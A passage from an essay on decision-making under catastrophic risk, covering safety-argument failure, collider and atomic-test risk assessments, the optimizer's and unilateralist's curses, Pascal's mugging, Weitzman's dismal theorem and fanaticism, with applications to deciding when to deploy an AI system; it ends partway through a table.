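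The probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, P(X | not A), is the hardest number to estimate. A bad argument for safety doesn't make a system dangerous, since many bad arguments have true conclusions. A reader who discards the argument is left with the risk estimate they would have made without it. For a dropped pencil, that risk is negligible, and Ord and colleagues add that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. For a technology that some experts already think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, one in a thousand would be much too low. Using 10% instead raises the reported risk from one in a billion to about one in 10,000.

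The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their own reasoning is wrong, in which case readers should take reported figures at face value. The risk in the example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times what the assessors reported.

### Theory, model and calculation

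To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general background science, the model applies that science to the case, and the calculation works out what the model implies. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the purpose, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate and the other two each have a 99% chance, the argument has about a 2% chance of failing.

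Calculations often go wrong. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of about one in a thousand for each simple calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

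A model can leave out something its authors had the science to include. In 1954, the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. They were leading physicists, and they knew the problem was dangerous. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

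Theories fail less often, but nobody can correct for the failure at the time. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for heat from radioactivity, because no one had discovered it yet.

A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if both are flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if both arguments also rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, and more arguments resting on the same assumption can't bring it below that.

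### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more nuclei fuse and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in a 1991 interview that he checked the idea at once and found it "just incredibly unlikely" (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

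Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the case in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and still found that the air would lose more energy than the nitrogen released. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also mentioned a remote possibility of it spreading in some more complicated way, and said that the complexity of their argument and its weak experimental basis made further work highly desirable.

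The report gives no probability of catastrophe, and Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that it contains no result from which one could be derived. But in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had been Oppenheimer's superior in the early bomb work. According to Kent, Compton said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

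Bethe rejected the figure. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere. When Kent asked him about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. He thought the 1946 analysis didn't support any meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible bomb could create the conditions for ignition.

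Kent thinks Compton probably did say something of the kind, since he apparently never corrected Buck in print. If so, the remark is evidence about Compton's values rather than about the atmosphere. It suggests that he found a risk of about three in a million, or 3,000 expected deaths for every billion people alive, just acceptable in wartime. Anyone applying the argument-failure formula to the test has to take the physicists' conclusion as a P(X | A) of practically zero and then judge for themselves how likely Konopinski and his colleagues were to have missed something.

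### The bounds for the Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Physicist Frank Wilczek remarked in *Scientific American* that such a machine might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. He didn't think a disaster was plausible, but newspapers reported the story. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

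The feared strangelet would be stable and negatively charged, so it would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them, and grow until it had consumed the Earth. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the later version of the panel's report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues give theoretical reasons for thinking each necessary condition unlikely. They also point out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

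Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the lunar argument. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving very fast and would probably break up, but one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be almost at rest. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the probability of producing a dangerous strangelet to at most 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the probability is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years.

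Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent showed that this doesn't follow. If the yearly risk were as high as their limit allows, the expected number of catastrophes in 500 million years would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

The Brookhaven panel made a similar mistake in the first version of its report. Kent reports that it said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". He suspects that the panel asked what would have happened to the Moon if a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain. Cosmic rays would then have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets there, and the Moon could hardly have survived. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival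 is weak evidence against a risk of that size.

Kent converted the limits into expected deaths by multiplying them by a world population of 6 billion. The figures for the panel are those in its revised report:

| Source and assumptions | Upper limit over ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, rapid destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
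| Brookhaven panel, least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Brookhaven panel, intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

A risk limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about the same as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Multiplied by a world population of six billion, it gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd".

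The limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. De Rújula's complaint would be fair if anyone took them as a forecast. A risk above the bound would probably have left visible traces in the sky. The actual risk could be far lower, and if current theory is right, it is zero. Nobody has shown that RHIC could be expected to kill 120 people, or even one. Kent argues that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would be willing to go ahead with the risk at its upper limit.

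For comparison, Kent took a British rule for nuclear waste under which a yearly chance of more than one in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable, which is a limit of five expected deaths per million years. For a catastrophe that would kill all 6 billion people, the equivalent limit is a chance of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, roughly two million times stricter than the bound from supernovae. Counting future generations at full value would lower the limit to about 10⁻²². Kent grants that this benchmark leaves out the benefits of the research, which might include a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. He replies that benefits could justify a risk but not make it negligible, and that the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible.

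After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds. Jaffe and colleagues state in the revised report that they don't try to decide what limit is acceptable or to weigh the probability of disaster against its severity. They rest the case for safety on the theoretical arguments and say that the bounds were never central to it. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible, but notes that it differs from the one Brookhaven had publicised. As far as he knew, the laboratory never sought fresh authorisation based on the revised report, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

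The theory and the bounds are more persuasive together. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the theoretical arguments are wrong, and that the lunar evidence would then still limit the risk to 10⁻⁵. The total risk would be at most about 10⁻⁸, or 60 expected deaths. This estimate assumes that the lunar bound still holds if the theory is wrong. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, lists ways it might not. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, for example, the lunar evidence gives no useful limit. If strangelets last for minutes or years and then decay, those made in space would be gone before they reached a star, but those made on Earth could still do harm. The panel replies that such possibilities weaken the bounds without making strangelets any more likely. This is correct, but it means the argument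 for safety then rests on the theory alone.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated an upper limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² a year. This was lower than the old figure, but nobody who wrote the official safety case had noticed the flaw.

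### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, raised a different fear, that it might create a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for the collider's safety changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. A CERN group then argued in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this process, and in 2004 a leading theorist of black-hole evaporation questioned it.

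Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built their 2008 analysis from successive arguments. Several theories imply that small black holes evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have been stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, yet both survive. If black holes are both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each argument covers some of the risk that remains if the previous one fails. In CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues likewise expected black holes to evaporate but also relied on the fact that stars and other bodies have survived cosmic rays.

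Neither document gave a probability of disaster. Johnson describes how the wording became firmer as it passed upwards. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the official assessment found no conceivable danger, and CERN's scientific policy committee spoke of "proof". CERN's chief science officer told a reporter that officials had been told to say the probability was zero. CERN had some reason to avoid numbers, since the public may well mistake a bound for an estimate. But P(X) can't be zero, because the argument could be wrong.

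Ord and colleagues calculate how confident society would have needed to be that the LHC was safe. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one such argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure. A physicist could argue that the chance is far below 0.15% because destroying the planet is such a specific outcome. That additional argument has some force for a collider, but CERN's assessors had not made it.

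### The space shuttle

NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*, pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

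Even someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, and gave the engineers' figure only a 1% chance of being right, should have put the risk at about 1 in 9,000. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two flights killed their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68.

The shuttle risk that both groups were estimating was large enough to show up within a few decades, unlike the risk from the colliders. There will never be a comparable record to show who was right about strangelets.

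### Choosing the best-looking option

Even unbiased estimates can mislead a developer that uses them to choose between designs. Suppose it has ten designs for a system, each with a true 1% risk of catastrophe. Each design's test is equally likely to return 0.5% or 1.5%, so the results are right on average. But there is a 99.9% chance that at least one design scores 0.5%, and the developer will pick one that does. With the values from the worked deployment, that design appears to be worth 0.50 when it is worth nothing.

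The option that looks best is likely to be overrated, because errors in its favour helped it look best. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The problem gets worse with more options and less reliable estimates. It also favours new technologies over familiar ones, since an option that nobody understands well is more likely to be greatly overrated.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar options before comparing them. If the designs' true risks vary about as much as the test errors do, the developer should move a score of 0.5% roughly halfway back to the average of 1%, giving 0.75%. But an unprecedented system may have no similar options from which to calculate an average.

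The unilateralist's curse arises when several developers can each release the same kind of system without the others' consent. Suppose the true risk is 2%, which gives release an expected value of −1, so none of them should release it. Each developer makes its own estimate and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is worthwhile.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one releases |
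|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The outcome depends on whichever developer is most optimistic, even though none of them is reckless or selfish. If release instead required six of the ten to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Giving every developer a veto would let the most pessimistic one block systems worth having.

A developer can also correct for the curse by itself. If nine competitors with similar information have decided against releasing a system, the tenth should suspect that its own risk estimate is too low. That inference is weaker if the others held back for commercial reasons, or if the tenth knows something they don't. A vote doesn't help if all ten relied on the same flawed safety argument, because they will all make the same mistake.

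### Outcomes nobody listed

Jeffrey's formula requires a set of states that covers every possibility, and no one can write such a list for a new technology. In the strangelet debate, for example, both groups of physicists held that a positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel other nuclei. Kent pointed out that this is true on Earth but may not be inside the Sun, where pressure could overcome the repulsion. A strangelet could reach the Sun in contaminated detector parts, because laboratories sometimes reuse such parts in spacecraft, and some spacecraft travel towards the Sun. Neither group had seriously considered this danger. Kent thought it small but said that contaminated material would need careful handling.

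A decision-maker can add a state called "something else" and give it a probability and a value. For example, the adviser who puts the risk in the worked deployment at 0.1% might add a 2% chance of some development they have not considered, and assume that one in ten such developments would be catastrophic. The total risk then rises to about 0.3%, enough to make a year's delay better than deploying now. The 2% and the one in ten are guesses, but leaving the state out amounts to guessing that the added risk is zero.

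Unlisted outcomes can also be good. Research has often had benefits that no one foresaw, and a developer could claim that such benefits cancel the unforeseen harms. In a choice between deploying a system and withholding it permanently, there may be no way to tell which are larger. But if the developer only delays deployment by a year, most of the unforeseen benefits will still be available, and some of the unforeseen dangers may come to light while the developer can still act on them.

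## Can a tiny probability of an enormous loss decide everything?

The break-even probability is roughly 1/L, so if the loss is 10,000 times the gain from success, a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss is enough to rule out deployment. If the loss is a million times the gain, a one in a million chance is enough. A developer can rarely show that a new system's risk is below that level, because the chance of a flaw in the safety argument usually adds more risk than that.

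Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could easily put L at a billion or more. The expected-value rule would then forbid almost any deployment with a conceivable route to extinction, however far-fetched. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the implication that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any moderate one that is certain.

### Losses that grow faster than their probabilities shrink

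Sometimes the expected loss is infinite. Suppose a deployment is worth 1 if it succeeds and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that disasters come in levels with no upper limit. A disaster has a one-half chance of being level 1, with a loss of 3, and a one-quarter chance of being level 2, with a loss of 9. Each further level is half as likely as the one before and three times as bad, so level n adds 0.01 × (3/2)ⁿ to the expected loss, an amount that grows with n.

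| Levels counted | Chance of the last level | Loss at that level | Expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 59,000 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 million | 3.5 billion | 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 100 billion | 206 trillion | 5,750 |

The expected loss keeps growing however many levels are counted. A developer who stops at level 8 will deploy, because the expected gain of 0.99 exceeds the expected loss of 0.74, but including level 9, which has about one chance in 51,000, reverses the decision. If each level were only one and a half times as bad as the one before, the infinite series would add up to 0.06, and the distant levels could be ignored. There is little evidence on whether losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, because the disasters in question have never happened.

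Even if deploying a system has an infinite expected loss, the expected-value rule may not favour withholding it. Withholding it may also leave some chance of the same series of disasters, perhaps because a rival releases a similar system. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the rule can't rank them.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named a problem of this kind "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice its value the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer and points out that if Pascal gives the promise any chance of being kept, some finite reward would make the bet worthwhile. Pascal finally gives up the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

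The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) explains why infinite stakes make that argument useless as a guide. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so ignoring the wager and going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected value, because the person still has some chance of ending up a believer.

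This objection does not apply to the mugging, because every number in it is finite. Suppose the wallet is worth 1 and the mugger promises something worth two trillion in return, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering it. Handing over the wallet then has an expected value of 2, compared with 1 for keeping it.

One reply is that bigger promises are less credible. If the probability of the payoff falls by a factor of 100 each time the promise grows by a factor of ten, a bigger promise makes the bet worse. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that we should expect such a fall because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who applied this penalty strictly would not believe they were in such a position even when the evidence was overwhelming. A developer who reasoned this way could dismiss overwhelming evidence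 that its system could kill everyone.

### The dismal theorem

Expected losses can also be enormous without a mugger, because nobody knows how widely outcomes vary. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result of this kind and called it the dismal theorem. He considered people's consumption about two centuries from now, net of climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1.

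Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and economists know its average and spread. Very large falls in consumption are then so improbable that they hardly affect the calculation. But economists have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, so there is always some chance that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape in the middle but a fat tail, meaning that probabilities shrink much more slowly as outcomes get more extreme. The chance of a result at least five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3.5 million on a normal curve, compared with about 1 in 3,700 on a Student-t curve with ten degrees of freedom (a measure of how much evidence there is).

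The argument also depends on risk aversion. Weitzman used a standard utility function in which an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. With the degree of risk aversion he considered plausible, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.

The theorem follows from multiplying these values by their probabilities. Far out in the tail of the Student-t curve, doubling the fall in the logarithm of consumption makes a fall that large about 1,000 times less likely, but it squares the value of an extra unit. For large enough falls, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. People today should apparently give up almost everything to guarantee their descendants slightly more. At this level of risk aversion,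 expected utility is also minus infinity. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough for the expected value of an extra unit to be finite.

Weitzman didn't think anyone should accept an infinite answer. He capped the loss by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which people die, which he calculated from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. He valued avoiding one person's death at roughly 100 times their yearly consumption, so a person would want about 1% more consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. He presumed the figure for the survival of civilisation was much higher.

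The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on that figure. Weitzman calculated that if the figure is 1,000 times consumption, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33% if the figure is 100, and 98% if it is 10,000. Economists have no good way to measure this figure, which has much the same role as L in the break-even formula.

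### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus, who had pioneered the cost-benefit analysis of climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must shrink too slowly to offset that fall. He illustrated this with a simpler model in which the probability of consumption near a very low level c is proportional to cᵏ. If α measures risk aversion, expected utility is finite whenever k + 2 is greater than α. At Weitzman's preferred α of 2, expected utility is finite for every positive k, but it is infinite if α is 3.5 and k is 1. The original theorem needs less risk aversion to produce an infinite result because it puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes a fall to almost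 nothing far more likely.

Nordhaus also rejected the utility function. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could reduce consumption to zero. A society with this utility function would pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10²⁰, and real societies don't behave like that. He preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

His most useful objection for a decision-maker is that the theorem describes how bad the future could be, while a choice depends on what each option would change. If nobody can stop the very worst asteroids, for example, they don't affect which policy is best. Likewise, a tail of terrible outcomes counts against deploying a system only to the extent that doing so makes those outcomes more likely than delaying or withholding it would.

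Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of a rule for how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners might start with earthquakes likely to happen once in 100 years and get a distance of 100 metres, then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance settles, they can safely ignore the rest of the tail, but if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the answer depends on where they stop. The series of disasters above fails this test. Nordhaus thought climate change probably passed, partly because past collapses in consumption did not appear to have a fat enough tail to fail it, and he concluded that researchers had found "no loaded gun". But past collapses are weak evidence about an event unlike any of them, and that weakness is why people worried about the tail.

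Weitzman replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), pointing out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same family of utility functions. If that family gives absurd answers about disasters, the reassuring results of those models are also in doubt. Weitzman agreed that the loss was finite, but only because something like the value of civilisation limited it. The two economists therefore disagreed mainly about whether a cost-benefit analysis can be trusted when its answer depends on a limit nobody knows how to set.

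People who can't decide between the two economists shouldn't just follow the one they find more convincing. Rendall uses an insurance example to show why. One adviser tells a homeowner that the risk of fire is 1 in 10,000, and another says it is 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. Its expected value is $50 using the first adviser's figure, but $230 using the weighted average of the two, so the homeowner should buy it.

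### A trilemma

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every repair meant to avoid fanaticism while keeping the expected-value rule for ordinary choices has a serious drawback. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years with a probability of 0.999². After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

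Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Anyone who wants to explain this has to accept one of three positions:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure gain, however good, there is a large enough finite prize that an arbitrarily tiny chance of it is better.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
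- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. Non-transitivity violates one of the axioms behind the expected-value rule and exposes people to money pumps. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set it aside.

The same argument applies to losses. Someone who is reckless about losses would accept any certain harm to avoid even a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. A regulator with this attitude might let millions of people die of a curable disease because the cure had one chance in 10³⁰ of starting an even larger disaster.

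The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, arguing that rejecting it has consequences that are harder to accept. People who reject it must turn down trades that seem excellent, and they may have to base their choices partly on distant events that nobody can affect. Because the argument is comparative, its success depends on how bad the alternatives are.

Recklessness causes problems beyond strange bets. If a tiny chance of a large enough prize is always better than a sure smaller one, some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so a reckless person would trade any result they received for another try. Beckstead and Thomas also show that recklessness leads to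 an obsession with infinite rewards. They imagine a future society that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, but spends nearly all its resources looking for it instead of building a utopia.

### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

One way to avoid this problem is to put a limit on utility, so that beyond some point even a vastly larger gain or loss counts for only slightly more. Weitzman's minimum level of consumption limits losses in this way. A limit on utility rules out infinite sums and stops the mugger from always winning by raising the offer.

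But when losses have a limit, an outcome close to it can hardly get worse, which can encourage gambling. Suppose no loss can exceed 10,000 units, and that a billion deaths count as a loss of 9,000 and eight billion deaths as 9,900. A 90% chance of eight billion deaths and a 10% chance of none then has an expected loss of 8,910, so it counts as better than a billion deaths for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on losses especially implausible for this reason, and because additional lives full of suffering don't seem to matter less as their number grows.

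A limit on total value also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be close to the upper limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. A limit also doesn't stop every unlikely possibility from deciding a choice. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good historical records but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the records are right, the world is already near the limit and further benefits add very little value. The utopians may therefore reject a policy that almost certainly helps everyone in favor of one that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

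A limit may also make little difference in practice. If L can't exceed a billion, a one in a billion risk can still decide whether to deploy. People who are unsure whether utility has a limit may not avoid the problem at all, because if they average the utilities given by each view they find possible, even a small weight on a view without a limit makes the average unlimited. Beckstead and Thomas note that someone could follow the most probable view instead, though Rendall's homeowner example shows how harmful it can be to ignore the less probable one.

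### Ignoring small probabilities

The other main way to avoid this conclusion is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. It fits ordinary behaviour, since most people ignore the risk of being hit by a meteorite when they go outside.

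The simplest rule for ignoring small probabilities fails because the probabilities depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose a developer ignores anything less likely than one in 10,000, and its system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If it divides that risk into 200 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in 20,000, and the developer can ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small fixed share of the probability at each end, and uses the outcomes there only to break ties. Dividing the catastrophe into scenarios no longer helps the developer, because together they still make up the worst 1% of the ranking.

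This version still has a sudden jump at the threshold. If the threshold is one in 10,000, a risk just above it that would kill a few people can decide the matter, while a risk just below it that would kill everyone can't outweigh any ordinary benefit. No threshold seems to separate sensible caution from fanaticism, since a long shot at 1.1 in 100,000 is no more reasonable than one at 1 in 100,000. As with Barrington's rounding, many separate risks below the threshold can also add up to a serious one. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who discount small probabilities violate the independence and continuity axioms and can be exploited by money pumps.

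Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, notes that the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances let federal agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. He proposes telling agencies not to ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. He would also require them to explain carefully in words any calculation that depends on a very low probability of a very large cost or benefit. Outsiders could then see which unlikely event had decided the matter and why the agency took it seriously, though the paradox would remain.

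In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to the trilemma that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, rather than try to repair the rule, since they managed without the theory for most of history. This is reasonable for the devil's tickets but less helpful for deployments, because a developer who may decide when the theory fails can discard any calculation it dislikes.

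### Enormous promised benefits

Fanaticism can justify a deployment as easily as it can forbid one. Suppose the developer in the worked deployment claims a one in a billion chance that its system will bring benefits worth a trillion units. That adds 1,000 to the expected value of deploying, enough to make it positive even if the risk of catastrophe is 95%. A critic could then claim a one in a trillion chance of a loss of 10 quadrillion units, which subtracts 10,000. Each side can keep reversing the result by claiming a larger possible gain or loss, without offering any evidence about the system.

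Rendall describes the same difficulty for climate policy. High emissions might cause a catastrophe, but cutting them could conceivably lead to a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. He answers that if the stakes are finite, the probabilities still matter, and scientists understand how emissions could cause a disaster much better than they understand how cutting emissions could. Most far-fetched stories about a decision have equally far-fetched opposites, and there is often no reason to think one more likely than the other. Knowing how one of the outcomes could come about gives us a reason to weigh them differently.

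An enormous promised benefit must also be compared with what would happen otherwise. Suppose a long and flourishing future is worth a billion units, and deploying now instead of in a year raises the chance of reaching it by one in a million. That increase is worth 1,000 units. But if deploying now also adds a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss from endangering that same future is 10 million units. The value of the far future therefore favours deploying now only if doing so makes that future more likely overall, for example by preventing a greater danger from another source.

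### Disputes that don't depend on tiny probabilities

These problems don't arise in much of the argument over AI because, as Price noted, the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. A person who ignored everything below one in 10,000 would have to consider even the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and with an L of 99 the decision is an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits. Weitzman's illustrative figures for climate change were not tiny either. He guessed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, although he called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

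An AI developer whose critics put the risk of catastrophe at 3% therefore has to show that the estimate is wrong or that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk. Calling the critics fanatics, or comparing them to the victim in Pascal's mugging, does neither. The critics also need evidence for the 3%, and can't defend it by pointing to the size of the loss.

A single company's decision may change the total risk only slightly, perhaps from 3% to 3.0001%. Tail discounting would not justify ignoring this one-in-a-million increase, because the total risk is already well above any plausible threshold. Voting and pollution are similar, since each person contributes slightly to a likely harm rather than taking a small chance of causing an unlikely one.

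Tiny probabilities matter again when someone demands near-certainty that a deployment is safe. A critic who values the whole human future at 10 billion times the deployment's benefit must oppose it until the risk is below one in 10 billion. At a risk of 3%, the critic can object without valuing the future so highly, but if safety work reduced the risk to one in a million, the objection would depend entirely on that high value.

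## What rules have been proposed in its place?

A developer can accept every number in the worked deployment example and still reject the option with the highest expected desirability. Some critics think the expected-value rule gives rare disasters too little attention. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) argued that people who maximise utility can fail to prevent a catastrophe even when preventing it would cost little. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) calculated expected values for global warming and for asteroid collisions that could wipe out humanity, and found that these values gave no reason to act against extinction. They proposed a criterion that treats rare events on a par with frequent ones.

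Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, argues instead that under expected utility theory a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, and that whether it is depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be. The break-even formula supports this, because a large enough L makes any given risk unacceptable. Someone who only wants more caution can therefore keep the rule and raise L.

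People have more reason to look for another rule if they think L is already right or don't trust any value of p. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson points out that treating an expert's exact probability as known is a simplification, since experts make mistakes. He says almost every real decision involves uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

Some of the rival rules need a table of outcomes instead of probabilities. In the deployment example, a year of safety work halves the risk. This could be pictured as half of the dangerous systems having a flaw that the work would fix, and the other half having one that it would miss.

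| | No flaw | Fixable flaw | Unfixable flaw |
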